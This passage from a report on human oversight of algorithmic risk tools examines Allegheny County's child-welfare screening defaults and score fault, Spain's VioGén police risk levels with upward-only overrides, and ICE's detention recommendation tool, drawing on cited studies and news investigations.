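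For many reports, the screener sees a score and no default applies. The county has set rules for scores at both ends of the scale and has revised them several times. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version.

| | First version, 2016–17 (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | Later version (Rittenhouse and colleagues) | April 2024 (Allegheny County DHS) |
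|---|---|---|---|
| Event predicted | Removal from home, or another report | Removal from home | Removal from home |
| Default to investigate | Removal score of 18 or more for any child | Score above 17, with a child aged 16 or under | Score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 |
| Default to close | None described | Score below 11, with no child under 12 | Score of 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or over |
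| Screen in default cases | A number and the label "mandatory screen-in" | A protocol notice and no number | A protocol notice and no number |

In the first version, one model predicted removal and another predicted a new report, and the screen showed the higher score. A family could therefore have a displayed score of 19 without triggering the default. The county later dropped the model that predicted new reports because a high score on it could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Version 2 followed in late 2018 with new data sources and policies, and Version 3 in July 2019.

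The threshold changed which decision needs a justification. Supervisors already reviewed screeners' recommendations before the tool arrived, but a screener who wants to close a high-scoring report now has to persuade a supervisor to reverse the decision to investigate that the software has already entered. The low-risk default is weaker, at least in the version that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, because staff can investigate such a report without a supervisor's explicit approval. The two rules thus make it easier to err towards investigation. However, the default to close now covers many more families than it once did, including some with children of primary-school age.

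The "high-risk protocol" notice also doesn't show staff whether a family's score is 18 or 20, even though these are the cases in which they have to decide whether the family is an exception.

In the first 17 months, 26 per cent of the reports that staff were free to close should have triggered the default to investigate. Each point on the scale was meant to cover a twentieth of the children in the data, so about 15 per cent of children would be expected to reach the threshold of 18. Part of the reason for the higher share of reports is probably that each household is given the score of its highest-scoring child.

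### When the screen showed the wrong number

During the same months, a technical fault caused the tool to display many wrong scores. Some database queries for a family's history returned zero even though the family had a record, so the model could score someone with several earlier reports as if they had none. Until the end of November 2016, newborn babies also received a score of 0.

De-Arteaga and colleagues saw that the fault had created a natural experiment, since hotline staff had been shown false scores by accident and it would be unethical to do this on purpose. The researchers recalculated the scores from the proper records and compared the displayed score with the corrected one. The corrected score is what the model would have shown without the fault, not the truth about the family. It also includes some hindsight, because staff may change their view of who the perpetrator is after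 the first call.

The later paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, covers 10,946 reports from August 2016 to December 2017. The displayed score matched the corrected one in only 2,458 of them. It was too low in 5,836 and too high in 2,652, though often by only a point or two. The fault affected the threshold more seriously. Of the 2,849 reports that should have carried the "mandatory" flag, 1,958 did not, and another 41 reports carried it by mistake.

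The 2020 paper found that, among families with similar displayed scores, screeners were more likely to investigate those with higher corrected scores. Screeners who simply followed the displayed score would have treated these families alike. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose corrected score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and for 15 per cent in the second.

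The later paper instead compared families with the same corrected score, using a regression that also controlled for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds that screeners investigated a family whose displayed score was too low were about 1.7 times those for a family whose score was correct. If they had followed the displayed score, they would have investigated fewer of the families scored too low. Once investigated, these families also had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened. Screeners therefore seem to have avoided errors of omission.

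The evidence on errors of commission is less reassuring, and the two papers differ in emphasis. The 2020 paper reported that staff investigated 66 per cent of all flagged reports but only 57 per cent of those with a mistaken flag, and took this as a sign that they could spot a wrong flag. (The two papers give different overall investigation rates for much the same period, so their percentages should not be compared.) The later paper compared mistaken flags with similar reports that had no flag. The flag more than doubled the odds of an investigation, and those investigations led to services less often. Both findings can be true, since staff may have resisted a mistaken flag more than a correct one and still have given it too much weight.

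The result is fragile because it rests on only 41 mistaken flags. Its p-value of 0.02 is above the strict limit of 0.01 that Fogliato and colleagues had set, though below the more common 0.05. They call it a hint that a flag requiring a supervisor's approval, the one feature that separates this tool from a purely advisory score, might cause errors of commission.

### What the fault can reveal about automation bias

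The fault can be used to rule out blind obedience, but not to measure how much the score influenced staff, because its errors were not random. Queries that wrongly returned zero could affect only families who had something on file, so a score that was too low often belonged to a family with a long history. Screeners may have investigated these families because they were at greater risk. Fogliato and colleagues confirmed that the errors were not random when they found that they could partly predict the size of the error from the features of a case. To get around this problem, they looked at what investigators later decided, but those decisions cover only the homes that investigators visited.

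The error was also comparatively easy to work around. The missing history was still in the data warehouse, so screeners who read the file before running the tool would have seen it, even if they did not notice that the score was wrong. Both papers suggest that a list of the model's inputs might have exposed the fault to staff, which implies that staff had not found it. A model can also be wrong when its data are right, for instance because a violent partner has moved out, and this fault does not show how screeners handle errors of that kind.

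The missing flags make it harder to say what the threshold itself achieved. After the tool arrived, staff investigated 77 per cent of the reports that should have had a flag, up from 65 per cent, while the rate for other reports fell from 61 to 49 per cent. The regression found this jump for the highest-risk group but, on average, no stronger link between decisions and the score itself. The jump is consistent with the rule about approval, but on this evidence the rule cannot account for all of it, because more than two thirds of the reports that should have had a flag never showed one, and staff investigated them about as often as the reports that did. Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations: most families in the unflagged reports still had fairly high displayed scores, and the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general.

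In an early study by Chouldechova and colleagues, which Allegheny County DHS summarises, supervisors used their power to override the default in about a quarter of "mandatory" investigations. The study also found that screeners' decisions followed their own ratings of risk and safety more closely than they followed the score.

### Staff who had never worked without the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought experience might explain why screeners coped with the fault. Many had learned to read raw records before the score existed, and the researchers asked whether people hired later would do as well. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) studied this question at the same hotline and found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool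 arrived.

Newer staff may not be deferring to the tool. Senior workers were also far more likely to send a report for investigation, even at the same score, which alone would weaken the link between their decisions and the score. Closer agreement with the score also doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. But the difference between newer and senior staff does limit how far the reassuring results from 2016 and 2017 apply today. Staff turnover in child protection is high, so an agency can gradually lose the people who know how to decide without the tool, while its safeguard still depends on them.

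### Guessing at the model

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed Allegheny's screeners at work and interviewed them for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. According to Allegheny County DHS's summary of the study, screeners used the details of an allegation to build an account of what was happening in the family and why, which informed their decision to rely on the score or overrule it. A designer would want something close to this, since the allegation contains facts that the model doesn't include.

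The screeners had much less information for judging the score itself. Despite training, they did not know which data the tool used or how much each item counted. Some reran it with slightly different details to see whether the score changed, and one asked a researcher to explain the system. Changing one input at a time is a sensible way to explore a model, but a few trials on live cases can easily suggest the wrong rule, and some of the screeners' conclusions were mistaken. Some also felt pressure to follow the tool, or did not want the extra work of disagreeing with it. They thought that managers discounted their feedback about it.

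According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners also did not learn what happened to a family after making a recommendation. Even after overriding the score a hundred times, a screener could not find out which overrides were mistakes, so experience with the tool may build confidence without improving judgement.

Allegheny County DHS accepted much of this in its 2024 paper. It planned a training module for new staff on how the tool works, and individual guidance on the kinds of override that tend to improve or weaken decisions. It was also considering replacing the single score with separate scores for different outcomes. Individual guidance would address the biggest gap, but it requires the county to know which overrides were right. If the county judges overrides by whether a court later removed the child, it will teach screeners to predict removals, which the model already does.

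### Race: three ways of deciding

Studies of this hotline seem to disagree about race because they compare the tool-assisted screeners with different alternatives. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that relying on the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children, and that screeners reduced it to 9 per cent. Their interviews suggested that workers looked at the whole case and made allowances for the tool's limits.

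Fogliato and colleagues made a similar comparison but also included the period before the tool was introduced. For the last row of this table, they assumed that the tool would select the highest-scoring reports for investigation and that the overall investigation rate would stay the same.

| Who decides | Reports with a Black child investigated | Other reports investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
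| Screeners before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Screeners could have produced these figures without recognising a bias in the score and correcting it. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another score above the cut-off, a gap of 20 points. If officers follow the tool in half of all cases and toss a coin in the rest, the rates become 55 and 45 per cent, which halves the gap without anyone exercising judgement. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that screeners treated the score differently for Black children, but they did find that, at the same score, screeners were more likely to investigate a report with a Black child than one without.

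Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with and without the tool. Before 2016, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child, and 6 points more likely when the two had the same risk score. With the tool, both gaps shrank by about 3 points. The gap between Black and white children in the rate of removal from home within three months also fell, by 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. The changes were concentrated among high-scoring reports, where the default is to investigate.

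These results are compatible with Hao-Fei Cheng's. Part of the racial gap arises because Black families have higher scores on average, and part because screeners treat families with the same score differently. A tool deciding alone would remove the second part but leave the first in full, while screeners without the tool reduce the first part but add the second. A presumption of investigation above a fixed score makes staff treat high-scoring families more alike, which reduces the second part, and their freedom to depart from the score limits the first. The combination can therefore produce a smaller gap than either the tool or the screeners would alone.

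The findings of Rittenhouse and colleagues still conflict with those of Fogliato and colleagues, who found that the tool left the gap unchanged at 9 points. The most likely reason is that Fogliato and colleagues had less statistical power. They had 23,626 reports and stopped at the end of 2017, when most of the flags were still missing. Their estimate for flagged reports points towards a narrower gap, but it is too imprecise to count as a finding. Rittenhouse and colleagues had more than three times as many reports and followed later versions of the tool.

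Their own method depends on the assumption that the gap would have stayed on its earlier course without the tool. They found no sign of a diverging trend before 2016, and for removals they used reports that must be investigated by law as a comparison group. Two of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, were on the team that built the tool. The county also commissioned an evaluation from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince at Stanford University, who used a different method and, by the county's account, found that the gap in investigations narrowed by 32 per cent.

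The comparison with the tool alone shows what the county would be moving towards if it relied more on the score. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the comparison as "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to run without people. The county does not use it that way, but a presumptive threshold shifts part of the decision to the tool, and that part grows whenever the county widens a default or supervisors become more reluctant to override one.

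None of these studies establishes whether the threshold makes children safer, because they evaluate decisions mainly by whether the agency opened a case or a court removed the child. In 2024 the county still listed evaluations of child safety among its future tasks. The Colorado researchers, who did have hospital records, estimated that a compulsory threshold would add little to child safety.

### The tool's status and the federal government

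The county still uses the tool. Allegheny County DHS's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents it as a support for professional judgement and describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". This is less precise than the model's actual target, which is court-ordered removal. Courts remove some children whom nobody has hurt, and many cases of harm never reach a court. A screener who relies on the page's description will think that the score measures danger directly.

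Federal lawyers have taken an interest in the tool over concern that it could harden bias against people with disabilities, including families with mental health problems. The news agency AP (2023) reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints in late 2022, and that Justice Department lawyers had urged some of them to do so. One complaint concerned the Hackneys, a couple with developmental disabilities whose baby daughter went into foster care. Their lawyer told the ABA Journal, in *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, that the department had formally opened an investigation, but the department declined to comment. The county's page does not mention an inquiry, and it is unclear whether one is still open.

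Another part of the federal government is funding more such tools. On 28 May 2026, the Administration for Children and Families (ACF, 2026), which oversees federal child-welfare funding, announced $6 million for state, territorial and tribal agencies to pilot predictive analytics. It said counties had tested promising uses and it wanted to extend them to whole states. The official notice, ACYF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), set an application deadline of 13 July, and ACF's listing for the same grants (2026) provided for about ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each. Agencies may spend the money on building models, training staff to use them and evaluating the results.

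## VioGén in Spain: a police risk level that officers may raise

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of violence by men against their current or former partners. The rules let officers set a woman's risk level higher than the computed one, but not lower. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a screener can close a report that the county's tool has marked for investigation if a supervisor approves. VioGén dates from July 2007 and covers Spain except for Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own police forces. By January 2025 officers had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments with it, according to *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the Interior Ministry department in charge.

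### One report, from interview to risk level

A 2024 New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star, reconstructed the case of Lobna Hemid. On 11 January 2022, her husband smashed a shoe rack in their flat outside Madrid and beat her with one of the pieces. At the police station that night, an officer completed a 35-item form, and VioGén rated her risk "low". The police accepted the rating, and Hemid went home without further protection. Her husband was freed the next day after a night in custody, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

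The ministry's manual for this form, *Guía de Procedimiento 2020* (2020) from the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, sorts the items into five groups: the history of violence in the relationship, the aggressor's behaviour and record, the victim's vulnerabilities, any children, and aggravating circumstances. The last item is whether the victim thinks he could attack her very violently or even kill her. The officer fills in the form and should check her account against witnesses, medical reports and police records. The manual advises officers to let the woman tell her story and then ask open questions using her own words, rather than read out the items like a questionnaire.

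The assessment can go differently in practice. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) describes officers going through the online form with the woman, and reports that victims' groups complained about blunt questions. In Hemid's case, neighbours told reporters that the police had not interviewed them. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home.

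Many answers call for judgement, so an officer's discretion already affects the level that VioGén computes. For instance, the officer grades physical violence as mild, serious or very serious. Under the manual, an officer who hesitates between two grades should choose the worse one, and any attempted strangulation counts as very serious even if the woman needed no medical care.

Since 2019 VioGén has estimated the risk of another attack and, separately, the risk of homicide. The homicide calculation, called the H-scale, can move a case up from one of the lower levels. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled after its introduction, according to Juan José López Ossorio, the ministry psychologist in charge of the system. He declined to give AlgorithmWatch the formula but said it gives more weight to items that studies have linked to repeat violence. The system does not use machine learning,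 and its cut-offs stay fixed until the ministry changes them.

### Whether an officer can lower the level

The 2020 manual allowed officers to raise the computed risk level. The 2025 protocol of the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad keeps that rule for both first and later assessments. Officers see the computed level and may then raise it if they think the woman needs better protection, based on signs that the form's items do not capture.

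The protocol's override clauses provide only for raising the risk level. Other passages are worded more loosely, saying that officers can "modify" the result and that the final decision is theirs, whether or not they agree with the system. Officers must still make that decision under the protocol's rules.

The calculation can still produce a lower level when an officer completes a new assessment. The follow-up form in the 2020 manual includes favourable signs, such as the man having moved away or joined a treatment programme. The form also asks how much danger the woman thinks she is in and whether the officer agrees. The officer's opinion is therefore already an input, and an officer who later raises the level because of that same opinion counts it twice.

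Officers can also suspend active protection without changing the risk level. According to the manual, the level describes a potential danger, and a man in prison may be dangerous but unable to reach his victim. Officers can then make the case "inactive", but must reactivate it if his circumstances change. They can therefore lawfully act on some facts that make a high level temporarily irrelevant.

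Officers may also be able to lower the level informally. Under the 2025 protocol, they can repeat the first form until they send their report to the court, within a limit of 72 hours, and only the last version counts. This is meant to let them replace "don't know" answers with facts. An officer who thought the level too high could misuse it by softening an answer, and the change would not count as an override. There is no evidence of how often this happens, if it does.

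### What each level requires of the police

VioGén attaches compulsory measures to every level. The table lists the main ones from the 2025 protocol. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Main measures | Deadline for each later reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by telephone or in person | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
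| Medium | Personal interview, occasional surveillance of her home, workplace and children's schools, checks that he obeys court orders | 30 days |
| High | Frequent surveillance of his movements, request to prosecutors for an electronic monitoring device | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection by officers in person, intensive monitoring of the man | 72 hours |

For the three highest risk levels, the first reassessment comes after the first court decision on protection and within 15 days of the initial form. Officers may add measures at any level, so the risk level sets only a minimum of protection. An officer who thinks a woman at low risk needs occasional surveillance can arrange it without overriding her risk level. If a unit lacks the staff for a compulsory measure, the officer must tell those in charge of resources and record the problem in VioGén.

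The judge and the prosecutor also receive the level, along with the answer to each item. They receive later assessments only if the level has risen. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as "negligible", then the lowest level. The judge refused a restraining order, citing the rating and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later he killed her. In 2020 her family won a court case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and to protect her.

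### Errors, workload and blame under a one-way override

Officers can raise a VioGén level that is too low, but a level that is too high stays in place until the next assessment. Suppose VioGén gets the level right in 800 of 1,000 cases, too low in 100 and too high in 100. An officer with perfect judgement would correct the 100 low levels, so 900 would be right. If she could also lower levels, all 1,000 would be right. But real officers make mistakes, and a wrong reduction could leave a woman without protection she needs. The ministry allows only increases to prevent that error, and accepts more unnecessary protection as a result.

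Several other rules also favour higher risk levels. Officers choose the worse grade when in doubt, the H-scale can only raise a case's level, and courts hear about later changes only when the risk has grown. Still, 83 per cent of the 92,000 active cases in 2024 had one of the two lowest levels.

Rating too many cases as high risk burdens police units and eventually other victims. Raising a case from medium to high commits colleagues to frequent surveillance and weekly reassessments, and officers cannot offset this work by lowering another case. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer works with more than 100 victims. Overstretched officers may therefore hesitate to raise a level even though the rules permit it. A rule intended to err on the side of protection could then lead to fewer corrections than its designers hoped, although no published figures show whether it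 does.

The override also affects who gets the blame. If an officer raises a level and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the protection worked or was unnecessary. If she keeps a low level and the man attacks again, she can point to the computed result, but critics can reply that she could have raised it. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report on VioGén and similar efforts, thinks the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher on AI and human decisions, sees the opposite danger, that people will credit the system with successes and blame its failures on the humans who should have monitored it. Both may be right, since the computed level protects an officer from blame inside her organisation more than it does after a death. Because officers cannot lower a level, they never have to defend having done so after a woman is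 killed by her partner.

### Where the 95 per cent figure comes from

Critics who say that officers defer to VioGén often cite one figure, that officers keep the computed level in 95 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch attributes this figure to an unnamed 2014 study, The New York Times to Spanish officials, and Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, to an audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms. The three may be repeating one old result, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

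If the figure comes from the 2014 study, it predates the ministry's 2016 revision of the form, as well as the H-scale and the 2025 protocol. It can show that officers rarely overrode VioGén's risk level at the time, so if VioGén set more than 5 per cent of levels too low, officers left some of those errors uncorrected.

The 95 per cent agreement rate cannot show that officers stopped using their own judgement. Agreement rates are a poor measure of deference in any system, and a one-way override makes them worse. An officer who considers a level too high still has to keep it, and nobody can raise an "extreme" case. If VioGén had set only 50 of 1,000 levels too low, an officer with perfect judgement would have raised those 50 and kept the other 95 per cent. The rate also leaves out the judgement that officers use when they answer the items. It would be more useful to know what share of cases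 officers raised from each level, and what happened to those women afterwards.

Sanz Gallardo attributes the 95 per cent to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first value one receives. She argues that the level influences how officers interpret interviews and warning signs. This is less plausible for the first report, because the officer interviews the woman and answers the items before any level exists. Anchoring is more plausible later, when another officer takes over the case or a judge reads the file. Hemid's brother-in-law said he asked her lawyer for help and was told that the police would do nothing because of the low score.

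### What the homicides show

According to the ministry, current or former partners killed 247 women between 2007 and 2024 after a VioGén assessment. The ministry would not disclose the women's risk levels, so the Times used reports by a judicial agency, published in most years from 2010 to 2022, which gave the levels of 98 women whose partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of the 98 as negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, which mixes the judicial agency's count with the ministry's.

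The risk levels appear to have been better than chance, even though 55 of the 98 women killed (56 per cent) had one of the two lowest. Those two levels covered 83 per cent of active cases, so about 81 of the women would have had one of them if the levels had contained no information. The other 43 victims came from the 17 per cent of cases rated medium or above, where killings were nearly four times as frequent relative to the number of cases. This comparison is rough because the 83 per cent describes active cases in 2024, while the killings took place over more than a decade and under several versions of the form. Women at higher levels also had more protection, which should have prevented some deaths and made the levels look less accurate than they were.

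Homicide is also very hard to predict because it is rare. The 247 deaths amount to 0.03 per cent of about 814,000 reported victims. If VioGén had rated 17 per cent of all these women medium or higher, and that group had included all 247 who were later killed, it would still have contained about 560 women for each death. The ministry adds that some women were killed more than a year after the first assessment, and that some were killed by a different partner.

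The practical problem remains that more than half of the 98 women had a level that required the least from the police. Rarity does not explain every error, because some women withhold information out of fear or shame, and officers may not have time to look for it elsewhere. One woman, Luz, told the Times that VioGén repeatedly rated her low risk because she was afraid to tell the police everything. After a lawyer helped her, her level rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

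Repeat attacks are more common, so they make a better test. About 8 per cent of women at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those at low risk reported further harm, according to the ministry's figures in the Times investigation. The rate rises with the risk level, as it should, but a woman told that her risk is "low" may not expect a one-in-seven chance of further harm. The investigation gave no rates for the higher levels, so it is unclear how well the scale separates cases overall. Those rates would also need careful interpretation, because police protection may prevent further attacks on women at extreme risk.

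### The ministry's case and Eticas's criticism

The ministry says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 to about 15 per cent of cases since 2007, and calls VioGén's contribution an "incontestable fact". But the figures include no comparison group, and Spain also had new laws, courts and support services over these years, so VioGén may not have caused the fall. The figures also depend on women reporting a second attack. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has compared such tools, told AlgorithmWatch that VioGén was among the best available. He later told the Times that its effectiveness remained unclear, which is consistent with his earlier judgement if the alternatives are weak.

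There is better evidence that VioGén can rank cases. In 2017 López Ossorio's team reported an area under the curve of between 0.658 and 0.8. This is the probability that the tool gives a randomly chosen case with a repeat attack a higher score than one without, and chance alone would give 0.5. But the ministry's own staff produced the result, and it concerns an older form. It also does not show whether officers make better decisions with the risk level than without it.

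Eticas criticised the ministry mainly for secrecy. According to Sanz Gallardo, Eticas's audit found that outsiders could not learn the formula, the weights or the full evidence behind the model, and that nobody had done an independent technical audit. The ministry has refused to open the algorithm to outside auditors. This supports Eticas's complaint, but it also meant that Eticas could not recalculate risk levels or test whether particular weights cause errors. Its criticism of the secrecy is therefore better supported than any conclusion it could draw about the model's accuracy.

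### What VioGén 2 changed

The 2025 protocol took effect on 30 June that year and introduced a new version, VioGén 2. It also abolished the lowest of the five earlier risk levels listed by the Ministerio de Igualdad, "not appreciated", which the Times translates as "negligible". The ministry's reason is that the name suggested there was no risk, although some women at that level later suffered serious attacks.

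| Rule | 2020 manual | 2025 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Five | Four, starting at "low" |
| Officer's override | Upwards only | Upwards only |
| Victim whom police cannot find | Police may suspend protection after one month | After three months |
| Victim who repeatedly refuses protection | Police may suspend it at any level if no court measures are in force | Only at low or medium, on the same condition |

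The protocol also merges several instructions that the ministry had issued since 2019, so some of these rules may have changed earlier. Under the old rules, police could suspend a case at the bottom level, "not appreciated", without the contact and reassessment that a low-risk case required. With that level abolished, every woman now starts at "low" or above, and officers normally have to contact her at least once and reassess her risk before they close the case.

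Other new rules delay when officers can lower a risk level or close a case. If VioGén marks a case as one that could turn lethal, officers must wait at least seven days before the first reassessment, unless the level is extreme. The ministry wants to prevent the level from falling sharply during a critical period. Cases that were recently at medium risk or above go through at least three months of supervision before officers can close them in the ordinary way.

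Officers must also tell the woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, in a form that leaves a legal record, and agree a personal safety plan with her. VioGén supplies the standard advice for the plan, and the officer removes whatever does not fit her situation. The protocol leaves the most room for judgement when the man has a history of violence against other women. If the case meets a list of conditions, a specialised officer decides whether it is necessary and proportionate to tell the victim that he is already in VioGén. Officers may not disclose this routinely.

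Sanz Gallardo says the reform aims to widen human oversight. The safety plan and the duty to explain support her view, but the override clause does not, because officers can still only raise the risk level. Her evidence that officers defer to the score comes from the old system.

Since the reform, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025) has published statistics up to October 2025 that use the four new levels. The *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad de Madrid* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026), published in May 2026, is an agreement to bring units of the Madrid regional government into the system. This could affect overrides, since officers following the 2025 protocol should consider information from other institutions when they decide whether to raise a level at a follow-up.

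### The Basque tool and the judge

The Basque police use a shorter form, the EPV, and send its result to a judge. Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos examined this tool in *Judging the algorithm* (2022), with the help of a judge from the Basque courts. The police adopted the EPV in 2009, partly because they had too few officers who could assess the danger of severe violence.

Its developers started with 1,081 men whose partners had reported them. Police sorted the men into 269 who had committed severe violence or tried to kill, and 812 who had committed less severe violence. The developers kept the 20 items that best distinguished the two groups. The tool was therefore fitted to violence the men had already committed rather than to what they did next. VioGén's developers, by contrast, studied repeat attacks and later homicides.

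Each item that applies adds points, and the total determines the risk level. Valdivia and colleagues report that the tool classed about half of the severe cases as low risk. A lower cut-off would catch more severe cases but also flag more of the less severe ones, which were three times as numerous in the developers' sample. Whoever sets the cut-off decides how to weigh these two errors, and a judge who receives only the result does not see that decision.

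The judge gets the score with the police report, and sometimes with statements from the woman and the man. According to Valdivia and colleagues, judges know little about how the tool works and have no clear guidelines for weighing its output. VioGén's report lists the answer to every item, but judges are not shown how much each answer counts towards the score. If the system flags a case as potentially lethal, the report also includes a notice recommending further assessment.

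In a 2018 case, the Basque risk tool rated the risk of severe violence as low, but the judge read the report and concluded that the risk was high. The woman, whom Valdivia and colleagues call María, had reported her former husband. He had not threatened to kill her, but he was walking around her home and ringing the entryphone, and this stalking was affecting her mental health and her daughter's. The Basque form had no item for stalking, although VioGén's form includes harassment. Some Basque judges have only an hour to decide on protective measures.

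## Immigration enforcement in the United States and Britain: the recommendation and the effort of rejecting it

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports migrants in the United States, has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012. Spanish police officers may not lower the risk level that VioGén computes, but ICE officers may lawfully depart from their tool's recommendation in either direction. Even so, they almost never reject a recommendation to detain. The British Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next step in a migrant's case. Both tools recommend an action, and both agencies ask officers for a reason only when they reject it.

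### From points to a recommendation

ICE kept the rules of its risk-scoring tool secret until two American academics and their colleagues sued for them. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reconstructs the tool from the released documents. By early 2013 officers had to run it for nearly every adult they took into custody, and it now informs between 350,000 and 450,000 decisions a year.

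Congress requires ICE to detain some groups, such as people with certain criminal convictions. For others, ICE may detain the person, release them, or set a bond, a payment of at least $1,500 that lets them leave detention. An immigration judge can review ICE's decision, but only if the detainee asks, and many detainees have no lawyer to help them do so, so the decision often stands.

The officer begins by asking about special vulnerabilities, such as serious illness or pregnancy, and the software checks whether detention is compulsory. It then adds up points for danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and points for flight risk, mostly from the officer's interview. A fixed address or an American spouse reduces the flight-risk total. The software rates each total low, medium or high, and the two ratings together determine which of four outputs it gives: release, detain with the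 option of bond, detain without bond, or "supervisor to determine".

The officer records whether she agrees with the recommendation and gives reasons if she doesn't. A supervisor makes the final decision and must also explain in writing any departure from the recommendation. When the result is "Supervisor to determine", no explanation is needed because there is no recommendation to reject.

These levels differ from the child-protection scores in Colorado and Allegheny County, which estimate the chance of a defined event. Evans and Koulish asked ICE for the data behind its choice of factors and weights and received none. A supervisor can therefore learn from a "medium" flight-risk rating how many points someone has, but not how likely they are to abscond.

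### Changing the tool to match the overrides

In February 2013, soon after the national launch, supervisors were overriding a quarter of recommendations. The tool recommended detention without bond for 47 per cent of people, detention with bond for 33 per cent and release for 0.8 per cent, and left about 20 per cent to supervisors. Supervisors chose detention without bond for 76 per cent, bond for 15 per cent and release for 10 per cent. Their decisions were much harsher overall than the tool's recommendations, but they also released far more people than it recommended. Many of those releases probably came from the cases the tool had left to them.

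The most common reason for overrides was expedited removal, a fast procedure for deporting people without a hearing. The tool recommended bond for people in this procedure, but supervisors detained them without bond. The next most common reason was a record of drink- or drug-driving. Some field offices detained everyone with such a record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000, so the outcome could depend on the city where ICE made the arrest.

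ICE responded by changing the tool's scoring rules in January 2014. It told field offices in a memo that the new rules would bring recommendations closer to the decisions staff were already making and so reduce overrides. In February 2015 ICE changed the rules again to match the Obama administration's deportation priorities. This table shows the outputs for people with no special vulnerability whose detention was not compulsory.

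| Danger to public / flight risk | From 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low / low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low / medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low / high | Detain, bond possible | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium / low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium / medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, no bond |
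| Medium / high | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond |
| High / low | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond |
| High / medium or high | Detain, bond possible | Detain, no bond | Detain, no bond |

The points and cut-offs also changed, so the tool's recommendation for a person could change even if he had done nothing to become more or less dangerous. Suppose a man has two ordinary traffic offences from the past five years, arrived long ago, holds valid government identification and has lived for years at the same address with his American wife. In 2012 the tool would have rated him a low risk to the public and, because of his identification and family ties, just within the range for a low flight risk, so it would have recommended release. In January 2014 ICE lowered the top of the "low" band from four points to three, which would have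 made him a medium risk and sent his case to a supervisor. In February 2015 traffic offences stopped counting, and the tool would have recommended release again.

The 2015 rules also gave 14 flight-risk points to anyone who had entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014. Nine points were enough for a "high" rating, and home and family could offset only a few of the 14. Evans and Koulish object that a recent arrival may be a priority for deportation without being likely to abscond, and the Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention on the basis of flight risk and danger. Their objection is strong. A supervisor who sees "high flight risk" on the screen has no reason to suspect that the rating mainly reflects a date of entry unless she opens the underlying factors, which she doesn't have to do.

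Not every revision was harsher, as the table shows, but Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based the 2014 changes on what people did after release. Headquarters read the overrides as evidence that the tool was wrong, when they could equally have shown that some field offices were detaining people unnecessarily. Refitting a tool to match overrides raises the agreement rate even if no decision improves. In *The Human Factor*, a working paper on 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, Koulish (2019) likewise concluded that officers' preferences explain changes to the tool.

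### June 2017: no more recommendations to release

On 5 June 2017 ICE stopped the tool from recommending release. An ICE spokesman confirmed the change in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, but said the tool could still leave the decision to an officer. He also said it could still recommend bond, although documents that Evans and Koulish obtained show that ICE had removed this output in 2015.

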